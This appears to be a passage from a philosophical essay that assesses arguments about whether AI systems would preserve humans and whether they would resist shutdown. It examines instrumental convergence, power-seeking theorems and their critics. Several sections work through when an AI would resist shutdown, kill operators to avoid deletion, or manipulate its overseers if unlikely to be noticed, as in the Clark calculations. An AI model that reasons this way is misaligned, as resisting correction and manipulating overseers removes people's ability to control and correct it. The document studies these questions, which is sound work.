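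A persistence axiom that made a lineage care only about surviving shocks would lead it to help people more than selection favours, since full alignment in the worked case leaves it with twice as many instances after a shock as half alignment does. The lineage would also lose ground to less cautious competitors. More importantly, depending on people who may refuse to help is itself a danger to the AI. An AI that must persist therefore has a reason to end that dependence, and once it does, this argument no longer gives it a reason to preserve humans.

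An online proposal tries to prevent this by making it an axiom that anything that reduces the long-term viability of complex living systems also reduces the AI's own viability. This may be true now but false once robots can run chip factories. Designers might still protect people by somehow building the axiom in as a rule, but then the protection comes from the rule, and a different rule could have tied the AI's survival to something else. The proposal also needs a separate clause about autonomy, reproduction and the freedom to create knowledge, because an AI could keep living systems viable by locking everyone up.

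### An AI that will not risk ruin

An AI that can manage alone has no need of people, but it might not be able to know that it can. Rafa (2026), in *The Preservation Theorem*, uses this uncertainty to argue that a superintelligence would keep humans as a precaution. In simplified form:

1. The AI will not take an action that might ruin it when an almost free alternative exists.
2. Its development depends partly on the diversity of minds outside it.
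3. It can never exclude the possibility that its development would stop for good without humans, which would be ruin.
4. Preserving humans would cost it almost nothing.
5. Therefore the AI will preserve humans.

Ruin here is an absorbing state, meaning one the AI can never leave. It resembles permanent irrelevance, but it ends the AI's growth rather than its influence. Rafa estimates that preserving the biosphere would take about a billionth of the energy available to a civilisation that captures the whole output of its star.

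The argument uses Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to pick the action whose largest possible loss is smallest, counting every possibility that the AI can't exclude. The rule ignores how likely each possibility is. Rafa thinks this is appropriate because the uncertainty is "Knightian", meaning that no probabilities are available. The worst result of eliminating humans is ruin, and the worst result of preserving them is a trivial loss, so the AI preserves them.

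That comparison leaves out an obvious danger to the AI. Suppose it also can't exclude the possibility that humans will one day disable it permanently:

| | The AI's development would stop for good without humans | Humans, if preserved, would disable the AI for good |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate humans | Ruin | Small loss |
| Preserve humans | Small loss | Ruin |

Both rows now have ruin as their worst case, so minimax no longer ranks them. The AI's refusal to risk ruin when a safe alternative exists doesn't decide between them either, because neither option is safe. Rafa also calls elimination a "strictly dominated" strategy, which would mean it does worse in every column, but it does better in the right-hand column.

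Rafa argues that the AI needs humans because it can't predict what they will come up with. But then it also can't be sure that they will never come up with a way to disable it. A defender might reply that a superintelligence would be far too powerful for that, but if its power lets it dismiss this danger, it may also dismiss the danger of running out of ideas. Alternatively, the AI could preserve people but confine them and watch everything they build. That would reduce the danger of being disabled, but it would also take away nearly everything people value about being alive.

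Comparing probabilities would break the tie between preserving and eliminating humans. If the AI estimates a 0.1 per cent chance that it will stagnate without people and a 1 per cent chance that they will disable it, eliminating them lowers its risk of ruin. If the numbers are reversed, preserving them does. The conclusion then depends on a forecast, and the formal proof contributes very little.

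Rafa's reason for doing without probabilities isn't convincing. It relies on a theorem that no program can calculate, for every string of symbols, the length of the shortest program that would produce it. Rafa infers that nobody can assign probabilities to what human minds will produce in future. But people can make estimates without a general method for finding exact answers. Forecasters give a chance of rain even though they can't calculate the shortest description of next year's weather records. Without such estimates, an AI that tried to avoid every conceivable route to ruin would have no acceptable option, since even doing nothing might end in ruin.

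Rafa developed the proof over six rounds of attack by AI systems from Google, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. Grok, xAI's model, voted against it at the end. Rafa acknowledges that the others may have agreed because they learned from similar human writing, and that the theorem covers only an AI that is averse to ruin. For such an AI, the argument would give some reason to leave people free, because people under tight control may come to think alike, but no reason to prevent suffering, because suffering doesn't make people less diverse.

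### An agent that cannot destroy other agents

The most ambitious argument makes harming others a form of self-destruction. It comes from Axionic Agency, a project that tries to derive safe behaviour from the conditions for being an agent at all. The version in *The Non-Harm Invariant* (2025) amounts to this:

1. An AI that must persist must remain an agent.
2. To regard itself as an agent, it must accept general criteria for being one, such as a continuing identity and the ability to choose between possible futures.
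3. Humans meet those criteria.
4. An agent that destroys the agency of anything that meets the criteria undermines its own.
5. Therefore the AI cannot destroy humans and persist as an agent.

If this argument worked, it would protect people much better than the arguments from dependence and ruin. Harm here means collapsing another agent's options without its consent, so locking people in a comfortable compound or running their lives for their own good would count as harm.

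The argument's weak point is the claim that destroying someone else's agency undermines one's own. The *Axionic Agency FAQ* defends this claim by calling harm a performative contradiction, because evaluating an action presupposes agency and harm aims to destroy agency. But an attacker can destroy a victim's agency while keeping his own, which is all that his evaluation presupposes. For example, a kidnapper who demands a ransom has to see the victim's family as agents who can weigh their options and decide to pay. He understands their agency while violating it, and he remains an agent afterward.

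*Precautionary reasoning and AI survival strategies* applies a related argument from academic philosophy, Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency. Gewirth argues that any agent must value its own freedom and well-being, because it can't act without them, and that consistency then requires it to respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents. This argument has the same gap. An AI needs its own freedom to act, but it doesn't need anyone else's, so consistency seems to require only that it admit other agents have equally good reason to value theirs.

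*The Axionic Injunction* (McFadzean 2025), which lists ChatGPT 5.2 as a co-author, gives a more practical reason. It defines harm as irreversibly forcing another agent into a state where it can no longer function as an agent. The paper argues that where agents often do this to each other, coordination fails and everyone becomes harder to predict, so those who cause the harm also suffer from it. This is plausible among rough equals who have to go on dealing with each other, but much less so for a superintelligence that destroys all its neighbours at once, because nobody is left to make its surroundings hostile.

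McFadzean's rule also has an exception that lets an agent destroy another if every alternative would irreversibly end its own agency, but not merely to gain resources or dominance. If operators were about to permanently delete an AI that could stop them only by killing them, the exception would permit the killing. McFadzean's definition of harm also doesn't mention suffering, so an AI could impoverish people or cause them pain and still comply, as long as they went on functioning as agents.

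Some people may not count as agents. The project distinguishes "sovereigns", which have a continuing identity and can revise their own preferences, from "processes". According to *The Axionic Constitution*, anything that lacks the required structure is a process, however intelligent or sentient. A newborn baby would seem to be a process, and a patient with severe dementia might be one too.

An AI might define "agent" in a way that excludes humans. *The Non-Harm Invariant* dismisses this as gerrymandering, because an AI that counted itself as an agent and excluded others that met the same criteria would contradict itself. But an AI might choose a criterion that people don't meet, such as being able to inspect and rewrite one's own goals directly. In *Conditionalism and Goal Interpretation* (2025), McFadzean argues that the meaning of any finitely stated goal can change as an agent's picture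 of the world changes, and that better predictions don't prevent this. If so, the meaning of "agent" could change as well. McFadzean proposes limiting how interpretations may change, much as conservation laws limit what can happen in physics. Such limits might keep people from being excluded later, but only if the original interpretation included them.

The five-axiom derivation also links wrongdoing to self-damage. It starts from existence, identity, consciousness, non-contradiction and causality, on the grounds that anyone who denies one of them presupposes it. In 568 steps, it derives norms that include justice and truthfulness, and concludes that an agent which keeps violating them becomes incoherent and loses touch with reality. This conflates violating norms with holding contradictory beliefs. An engineer with contradictory beliefs about a bridge will build it badly. But a burglar who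 knows which house is empty, and when the owners will be back, has no contradictory beliefs, and burglary doesn't make him worse at planning. The derivation connects the two by defining ethics as precise modelling applied to action, which assumes what it needs to prove. Its claim about self-damage also applies only to conscious AI. It classes today's systems as tools and treats their safety as an engineering problem.

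### Declining to be an agent

Philosophers have debated a more general form of this idea, called constitutivism, which holds that certain norms bind every agent because they come from what being an agent involves. Christine Korsgaard, for example, holds that an agent constitutes itself through its actions and that the norms of practical reason and morality follow from this. Constitutivists hope to show the sceptic who asks why anyone should be moral that anyone who acts is already committed to morality.

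Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objected that the sceptic can decline to be an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", a being that resembles an agent but lacks whatever feature constitutivists consider essential. If someone tells the shmagent that it isn't an agent, it can reply that it doesn't care. Enoch compared agency with chess. A person who ignores the rules isn't playing chess, but that doesn't give them a reason to follow the rules unless they have a reason to play.

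Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replied that agency differs from chess because someone can step back from chess and consider whether to play, but considering whether to be an agent is already an exercise of agency. A shmagent that asks for a reason to be an agent is therefore already exercising the agency it claims to reject. Enoch's rejoinder, which Leffler (2019) quotes in *New Shmagency Worries*, is that the sceptic stands for a gap in the theory, not an opponent to defeat in argument, and that showing that people can't help doing something doesn't show that they should do it.

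Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, concedes that people can escape agency, and do so whenever they fall asleep. He compares agency to his office, which he can leave only by first doing something in it. He defends constitutivism by arguing that only agents can have reasons for action. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what reasons a squirrel has for what it does, and a shmagent's demand for a reason is equally confused. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* similarly argues that agency can give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Leffler disagrees, arguing that a sophisticated shmagent could have practical reasons without being an agent.

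The outcome of this debate matters little for human safety. Constitutivists are explaining what agents have reason to do, and a machine can do harm without having reasons in their sense. Ferrero accepts that beings indifferent to agency can exist, and denies only that they can take part in an argument about it.

Silverstein also doubts that a shmagent could be very similar to an agent, since something without the essential features of agency would be like chess without a board or pieces. This reply would matter more if respect for others were essential to planning, because an AI that lost that respect would then also lose its ability to plan. But it doesn't carry over to AI, since plenty of ruthless people plan extremely well without respecting others.

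The Axionic texts have the same problem. According to *Axionic Agency*, a reflective agent can't choose to destroy the core of its own agency, because choosing requires that core. But as Silverstein's office example shows, the agent needs the core only while it makes the choice, not afterwards. The FAQ acknowledges that a system can get around the constraints, but says that an agent which did so would have been replaced by a system that isn't an agent. That may be correct, but the new system would still control whatever the old one controlled.

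A persistence axiom would give the AI a motive to remain an agent, but whether that motive protects humans depends on how the axiom defines an agent. If being an agent means being able to affect the future, an AI that has just destroyed humanity still qualifies and has complied with the axiom. If being an agent also requires respecting other agents, the axiom does forbid destroying them, but only because the designer added that requirement, which a system does not need to meet in order to survive.

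*Alignment After Agency* describes systems that keep issuing commands after they lose their coherence as agents, and considers them harder to predict or correct than systems that have shut down. It proposes letting other parts of the architecture withdraw a failing system's authority without that system's consent. An AI with a persistence axiom would have a reason to resist this if the withdrawal might be permanent.

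## The instrumental convergence argument for self-preservation

The arguments for care and coexistence assume an AI that has to persist, whereas the instrumental convergence argument concludes that an AI with some other goal will try to survive anyway. Omohundro and Bostrom made the argument informally, and later writers turned it into theorems. The theorems depend on assumptions about the agent and its surroundings that are easy to miss in the informal version.

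### The informal argument

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) opens with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro argued that, even though nobody programs the robot to protect itself, without special precautions it will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for people's safety. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the survival argument to a single conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and a robot that is off plays no chess, then the robot should try to stay on. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell wrote of a robot sent to fetch coffee that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

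With the steps spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The agent chooses whatever gives its final goal the best chance.
2. The goal depends on what happens in the future.
3. The goal has a better chance if the agent is still running than if it is off.
4. The agent has some way of staying on that costs the goal less than a shutdown would.
5. Therefore the agent will try to stay on.

None of these steps depends on the goal being chess or coffee, so the argument applies equally to a program that tidies a calendar. Bostrom concludes only that the agent has a reason to survive, which other reasons may outweigh. This weaker conclusion doesn't need the premise about cost. He expects agents to have this reason across a wide range of goals and situations, but not all.

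### When survival doesn't help

Bostrom's argument requires a goal that extends some way into the future. A chess program whose only goal is to choose a good current move gains nothing by still running tomorrow. Omohundro also makes an exception for "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, though he thinks few real systems have them.

An agent with an ordinary goal may also achieve it best by ceasing to exist. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* notes that if two AIs share a goal, the weaker one may decide to destroy itself and leave the stronger one in charge. Similarly, if the company that sells the calendar program develops a better scheduler, the old program serves the calendar best by letting the new one replace it. Bostrom considers keeping one's goals more fundamental than survival for this reason. The calendar would be served far worse if the old program survived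 but the company retrained it to sell advertising.

An agent often still has a reason to survive after it finishes its task. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that there are 32 or that they all meet the specification, so it keeps checking them. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the agent has nothing better to do, even a small gain is a reason to keep running.

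Bostrom adds that powerful rivals complicate the argument in ways that nobody fully understands. He also warns that knowing an agent has a reason to survive isn't enough to predict what it will do. Similarly, a beginner playing a strong chess program can predict who will win but not the program's next move.

### A model of resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) formalizes part of the argument mathematically. Its model divides the universe into regions. The agent acts in each region, and some actions consume or produce resources. The agent scores the final state of every region, adds up the scores and follows the plan with the highest total. If every state of a region gets the same score, the agent is indifferent to that region.

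The main theorem concerns a region the agent is indifferent to. Let u be the highest total score the agent can reach elsewhere without taking anything from that region. If it can extract resources there without any lasting loss and use them to raise its total elsewhere above u, then every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. An agent that cares slightly about the region, with scores there that differ by at most Δ, will still extract resources from it whenever they can raise the total elsewhere above u + Δ.

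Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. Suppose the agent gets a point for every 1 in its own region, which starts as 0000, and people live in another region, which reads 1111. If the agent uses only its own region, it must burn two bits to change the other two, and it scores 2. If it burns the people's four bits instead, it scores 4. It leaves their region alone only if it values each of their bits at half a point or more. Even then, the people are safe only because their region already looks the way the agent likes it. If they preferred 0101, the agent would change or burn at least one of the zeros.

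These theorems are about resources, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model can represent survival only crudely. One way is to treat death as an event after which the agent has no actions that affect anything. A living agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do, so its best plan scores at least as high. It scores higher whenever some later action would raise the score.

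This assumes that staying alive takes no resources and that nobody reacts to it. If the calendar program refuses to shut down and its owner destroys the laptop in response, the calendar may end up worse than if the program had let her turn it off. The model also places the agent outside the universe and lets it foresee the result of every plan, so it shows what an ideal planner would do, but not which plans a real program would find.

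### Why most reward functions favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how common the incentive for self-preservation is across goals. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. The paper represents shutdown as a terminal state.

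Their main result about shutdown sets the discount rate to 1, so that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited time. This average depends only on where the agent ends up. Suppose the calendar program can end up permanently in one of three states: Off, a calendar sorted by urgency, or a calendar sorted by colour. If the three rewards are 5, 3 and 1, there are six ways to assign them to the states. Off gets the 5 in two of them, and staying on is optimal in the other four.

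The general argument relies on symmetry. If a reward function makes Off the best state, swapping the rewards of Off and the calendar sorted by urgency makes staying on optimal. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each assignment that favours Off has its own partner that favours staying on. At least as many assignments therefore favour staying on as favour Off. Because there is also a calendar sorted by colour, some assignments that favour staying on have no partner that favours Off, so for some sets of rewards, more assignments favour staying on than favour Off.

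Turner and colleagues use this vote to define "most reward functions". The rewards in any reward function can be shuffled among the states. One option beats another for most reward functions if, for every reward function, it does strictly better in at least as many distinct shuffles as it does strictly worse. With rewards of 5, 1 and 1, there are three distinct shuffles, and staying on wins in two of them. With 5, 5 and 1, it wins in one and ties in the other two.

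Counting this way doesn't require estimating how likely each goal is, but it weights every shuffle equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some goals are more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify good ones.

The result also requires a good deal of the environment and the agent:

- There are finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- Shutdown is a single state with nothing after it.
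- The agent can reach at least one other state and remain there, or at least two if staying on is to win some votes outright.
- The agent's policy is optimal, and it cares about the long run.

The last condition matters because an agent with a discount rate of 0 looks only at the next state. If Off and one other state are both one step away, neither is favored over the other, and the tendency to stay on disappears. Turner and colleagues have a result for every discount rate, but it requires the option with more choices to contain an exact copy of the other option, and this requirement is hard to satisfy. Irregular randomness in the environment can also break the symmetry.

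Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. Suppose a ghost is just to the left of the player. Moving left ends the game, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour not moving left, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

They also define a state's power as, roughly, the reward an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, and a state that offers a permanent choice among three others has a power of 3/4. They prefer this measure to empowerment, which requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether that number is odd or even.

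However, more power isn't always better for the agent's goal. In another example, one step leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3 because it is a detour for most goals. The case for avoiding shutdown is stronger than the case for seeking power in general, because an agent can't pass through a terminal state to reach another state.

Turner and colleagues say that their theorems don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Trained systems rarely have optimal policies, so extending the argument to them takes further work.

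### The simplest case

Suppose that shutdown leads to one end state and that staying on gives a choice of n others. Draw the value of each of the n + 1 end states independently from the same continuous distribution. One of them will be the best, and since all the draws are alike, each state has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of being that one. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/(n + 1), and

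P(staying on is optimal) = n/(n + 1).

This is 50 per cent for n = 1, 75 per cent for n = 3 and 99 per cent for n = 99. The shape of the distribution makes no difference. The calculation does, however, use all of the following assumptions:

- **Control.** The agent knows the value of every end state and can reach whichever it prefers.
- **No costs.** Only the end state counts, so resisting shutdown is free.
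- **One way to be off.** Shutdown always leaves the world in the same state.
- **Equal treatment.** The value of shutdown comes from the same distribution as the other values.
- **Independence.** Knowing the value of one end state reveals nothing about the others.
- **No ties.** A continuous distribution gives two states the same value with probability zero.

If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and staying on carries a penalty of 0.2, the probability that staying on is best falls from 75 to about 55 per cent for n = 3, and from 99 to about 79 per cent for n = 99. The assumption that the values are independent matters even more. If the n states always shared a single value, staying on would be best only half the time, however large n was.

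The assumption that there is only one way to be off is also questionable, because the world carries on after a shutdown. If the agent had n ways to stay on and could choose among k states in which to leave its surroundings before it went off, the probability would be n/(n + k). For a calendar program with three ways to stay on and three states in which it could leave the calendar, the probability would be back at 50 per cent.

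The probability is also over a random draw of values. Once the values are fixed, staying on is either optimal or not. A result of 99 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a particular AI has a 99 per cent chance of resisting shutdown, unless its designers chose its goal by much the same kind of draw.

### Human override as a cost

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to reach a similar conclusion without counting goals at all. Clark's claim is that people's power to override an AI is a cost to it whatever its goal, provided that:

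- the agent has complete and consistent preferences, and maximises how far it can expect to achieve its goal;
- the goal takes time, and the agent has to keep running, with the same goal, until it is done;
- people's existence and welfare are not themselves part of the goal;
- the agent treats the goal as settled, meaning that it expects an override neither to teach it anything useful about the goal nor to correct its own mistakes;
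- an override would, on average, set the goal back.

Let X* be what the agent expects to achieve if nobody ever intervenes, v the probability that somebody does, and L the average loss when they do. The agent then expects to achieve X* − vL, which falls as v rises if X* and L stay fixed. Suppose the calendar program expects to produce 100 orderly weeks without an override, and there is a 10 per cent chance of an override that would reduce that number by 60. It then expects 94 orderly weeks. If the chance of an override fell to 5 per cent, it would expect 97.

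The conclusion follows mostly because the premises already contain it. If a goal needs the agent to keep running, and the agent sees no benefit in an override, then the agent will see an override as harmful to that goal. Clark concedes that the claim is "nearly analytic", or true almost by definition. Clark avoids needing a distribution over goals by considering only agents for which an override is harmful. Whether the result applies to real systems depends on how many of them are like that, which Clark acknowledges is contested.

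The premise that the goal is settled seems the most doubtful. Suppose the calendar program sometimes double-books its owner, and she usually steps in when it does. Even if the program has no uncertainty about its goal of an orderly calendar, it should allow her interventions, because they make the calendar more orderly. For such an agent, the loss in Clark's formula can become a gain. Clark accepts this, and also excludes agents with incomplete preferences, which some researchers propose to build so that they won't resist shutdown.

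Even when an override is a cost, the agent may do best to put up with it. Clark compares compliance with other responses, such as making itself indispensable, influencing the people in charge or removing them. The net gain from one of these responses, compared with complying, is

R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d),

where q is the probability that it works, Δ the expected loss it then avoids, c its cost, p the probability that it provokes an override, d′ the loss from that override, and d = vL the loss the agent already expects.

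In the calendar example, d is 6 weeks. Suppose the program tries to talk its owner into intervening less. The attempt has an even chance of saving 3 weeks, takes half a week of effort, and would lose 80 weeks if it backfired. If the chance of backfiring is 10 per cent, the program loses 6.4 weeks on average and does better to comply. At 1 per cent, it gains about a quarter of a week on average. The program has an incentive to avoid an override in both cases, but it acts on that incentive only if its owner is unlikely to notice.

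Clark's more original argument concerns an AI whose goal is human welfare. Destroying humanity would defeat that goal, but manipulating the few people who can override the AI might not. Clark estimates very roughly that 20,000 people in AI companies and regulators could override it, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. Even if manipulation destroyed all the welfare of those 20,000, an AI that simply added up everyone's welfare would count a loss of only about 2.5 millionths of the total. It would accept that loss if being free of oversight let it increase total welfare by more.

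This argument assumes that manipulation harms only the people manipulated. Many theories of welfare imply that everyone is worse off when nobody can hold a powerful AI to account. On those theories, the harm extends to the whole population, and the calculation no longer favours manipulation. Clark agrees that the argument fails on such theories, but worries that training would tend to make an AI care about the kind of welfare that companies can easily measure, which may not include accountability. Such an AI could keep people healthy and comfortable while making sure that they never switched it off.

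### Survival without an instinct

If the instrumental convergence argument is sound, a capable agent will try to survive when staying on helps it pursue its goal. Its designer doesn't need to give it a persistence axiom or anything like an animal's fear of death. Leaving survival out of the utility function doesn't prevent this, because the agent works out the value of survival from the goal it does have. Evolution isn't necessary either, and Omohundro applies the same reasoning to committees and companies.

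Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. He points out that people don't have a drive to file their tax returns, even though nearly everyone who has to file one has a reason to. On this account, an AI would similarly have a reason to survive without feeling an urge to.

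## The case that the convergence argument is too weak

An agent can have a reason to survive and still accept shutdown. Money would help nearly everyone achieve their goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses this comparison to argue that the instrumental convergence argument predicts much less than its supporters think. Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions by calculating what an agent with random desires would choose, or by questioning whether a rational agent has to keep its goals.

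### From a useful thing to a catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Some things, such as survival and power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

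Bostrom infers the second claim from the first, but this ignores what an agent would have to give up in the pursuit. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, yet he is very unlikely to try to make it because he cares more about the time it would take. The argument that AI threatens humanity depends on the third claim, which is stronger still. Most people want some money and influence, but very few want to rule the world.

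Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies the same reasoning to survival. The usual argument starts from the claim that survival helps with a wide range of final goals, and concludes that agents with those goals are likely to avoid shutdown. The starting claim takes goals one at a time, but an agent may have several. Staying on helps the calendar program keep the calendar tidy, but if the program also cares about doing what its owner wants, and she wants it off, then staying on helps one goal and harms another. The conclusion is also too general. People worried about catastrophe need to know how agents behave when their actions would lead to one, which is exactly when many goals, such as human welfare, would count heavily in favour of stopping. Thorstad therefore thinks that the argument needs stronger steps:

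1. For a wide range of whole sets of final goals, an agent would raise its chance of achieving the set by surviving.
2. For a wide range of such sets, agents are likely to pursue survival even in situations where their actions would lead to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.
3. So they are likely to avoid shutdown in those situations.

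None of this follows from the original version. A supporter would have to say what the goal sets contain and how much weight each goal carries.

A supporter can easily answer part of this objection by restating the convergence argument for the agent's utility function as a whole, since a utility function can combine many goals and weigh them against one another. This doesn't help much, though, because whether survival raises total utility still depends on what the function contains.

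A better reply is that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe is not a typical agent. Suppose that 95 of every 100 AI systems care a great deal about people and 5 don't. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 of the caring systems and 1 in 10 of the others would act in a way that led to catastrophe. About 84 per cent of the systems that would act this way would then be ones that don't care about people, and human welfare would give them no reason to stop.

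This reply assumes that somebody will build the five uncaring systems, and Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this. He accepts that AI systems will often be misaligned in small ways. For example, a system that valued green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, but it would not sacrifice humanity for tea. The reply does rebut the claim that survival arguments need an implausible view of AI systems in general, because they need only a view about the few that go badly wrong.

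### When somebody asks the agent to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under six conditions, if an agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, it will try to prevent the press, and if it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause it. One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens afterward, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

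Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it when told to. A request can change an AI's preferences in a similar way, partly because it carries information. Suppose the calendar program values another year of work at 10 and shutdown at 0, and would count it as a loss of 1,000 to accidentally email its owner's medical notes to everyone she is due to meet. If it puts the chance of this at 0.1 per cent, staying on is worth about 9. If its owner then urgently asks it to shut down, and it raises its estimate to 5 per cent, staying on is worth about −40, so it shuts down.

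The program might also care about obedience itself. It would then no longer be indifferent to tampering with the button after a request, and Thornley's condition would fail.

Both responses depend on the program caring about the right things. If it cares only about tidy weeks, a leak of medical notes doesn't matter to it, and all it learns from the request is that its owner is about to switch it off. Thorstad accepts that such an agent might resist, but he wants an argument that agents would still be this unconcerned with people, or this confused about them, after an emphatic warning. He remarks that his dog doesn't always obey him but won't eat him. This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people have been breeding dogs for thousands of years to live with them.

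Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for training. Their model, as Thorstad reconstructs it, assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces the best behaviour in training. Training then places no limit on the rewards of states the agent never visited. In a new situation, for any reward function that favours shutdown, there is an equally likely one that favours staying on. With enough alternatives to shutdown, nearly all the reward functions favour staying on.

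Thorstad replies with the example of a person who comes across an unattended albino snake, having never seen one before. The person can steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away. The number of bad options hardly affects the chance that a decent person walks away, because that person has already learned about theft and cruelty. Language models also apply what they learn to new situations, though imperfectly. This argument seems to refute the assumption that all the reward functions are equally likely. It doesn't show that models learn the right lesson about shutdown, and Thorstad agrees that including plenty of shutdown requests in training would be sensible.

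### Random desires and even odds

Gallow grants much of what supporters of the convergence argument assume. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are assigned at random and who acts on them with perfect rationality. He then calculates what she would choose.

Let D(W) be how well a possible world W satisfies Sia's desires, and P_A(W) the probability of W if she chooses act A. Gallow assumes that:

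- the expected value of D(W) is the same number, μ, for every world;
- D(W) is as likely to exceed μ by any given amount as to fall short of it by that amount;
- the value of D at one world reveals nothing about its value at the others.

Sia prefers A to B if A has the higher expected utility. The probabilities for each act add up to one, so μ cancels out, and the difference between the two expected utilities is

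Σ [P_A(W) − P_B(W)] · [D(W) − μ],

where the sum runs over all worlds. Each term is as likely to be positive as negative, and the terms are independent, so the sum is also as likely to be positive as negative. This holds for any two acts in a one-off decision, however different their consequences. If A is letting people switch her off and B is stopping them, the odds are even.

With more than two acts, some may be more likely than others to be the best, but Gallow proves that each of n acts has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance, as long as each world includes the agent's choice of act. An agent with four possible responses to a shutdown order, one of which is to obey, would therefore obey at least 12.5 per cent of the time.

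He also finds that, if Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an uncertain act is an average over many worlds, good and bad, so the act is rarely the best or worst option. This preference for certainty doesn't obviously favour survival, because if Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, the future may be harder to predict with her in it than without her.

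The even-odds result is limited because it compares complete plans, and staying on is usually the start of many plans. Suppose Sia sees a different prize on each of ten days and can take only one. Any two prizes are equally likely to be the better one, but the first is the best of all ten only 10 per cent of the time, so she passes it up 90 per cent of the time. Gallow uses a similar example himself and concludes that Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later. If the first prize is shutdown, the same reasoning makes staying on optimal with probability n/(n + 1). His calculations are therefore compatible with those of Turner and colleagues, and the dispute is about which calculation resembles a real shutdown.

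Gallow denies that a bias towards more choices is a bias towards survival. His counterexample is a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, choose again. If the game lasts at most four rounds, she has five plans: take the safe option in the first, second, third or fourth round, or never take it. Only one plan starts safely, so if all five are equally likely, there is an 80 per cent chance that she plays roulette in the first round.

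The game does show that surviving doesn't always leave an agent with more later choices, but it does so by making the safe option the one that ends her choices. When somebody is about to switch an AI off for good, shutdown would end its choices, so the bias would normally favour staying on. It is less clear how strong the bias would be. In an online discussion of a draft of his paper, Gallow noted that an early act with many later choices is favoured because it begins more plans, but disfavoured because those plans are less predictable. He said he had no idea which effect would be stronger in the decision under discussion.

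### Counting what happens after shutdown

The world carries on after a shutdown, so it may be a mistake to treat shutdown as one outcome. Suppose that the calendar can end up sorted by urgency, by colour or by person, and that the program can choose among these if it stays on. Each separate outcome gets a value at random from the same normal distribution. The chance that staying on is best then depends on how one describes shutdown:

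| What follows shutdown | What counts as a separate outcome | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|
| A single state, Off | Off and the three layouts | 75% |
| A layout that the owner picks at random | Each layout, with the program on or off | 81% |
| A layout that the program picks before it goes off | Each layout, with the program on or off | 50% |
| A layout that the program picks before it goes off | Each layout only | 0%, because it is always a tie |

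Splitting shutdown into several outcomes can make staying on look better. If the owner picks the layout at random, the value of shutdown is the average of three values, which is rarely higher than the best of the three outcomes the program could choose by staying on. The argument for survival weakens only when the program can choose what happens after it shuts down. If it could also choose between two successors, shutdown would offer six outcomes and staying on would offer three, so staying on would be best only a third of the time.

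In practice, an agent can usually influence what happens after it is gone, but it can influence more by staying. This gives some support to the convergence argument but not to any particular percentage, because nobody has a natural way to decide how finely to divide the outcomes. For example, a calendar with ten appointments can have three layouts or millions, depending on whether their order counts.

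Thorstad turns this problem against Turner and colleagues. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Supporters who accept this would have an easy way to make AIs harmless, by telling them about Dreamland. They could reply that a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then their argument would no longer rely on the number of states.

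The second answer is better, and it needn't be a concession. People build AIs to arrange calendars, write software and make money. Goals like these depend on many differences between states of the outside world, but on hardly any between states of counting sheep. If training produces such goals, agents would have more to gain outside Dreamland. But the theorem doesn't show that such goals are likely.

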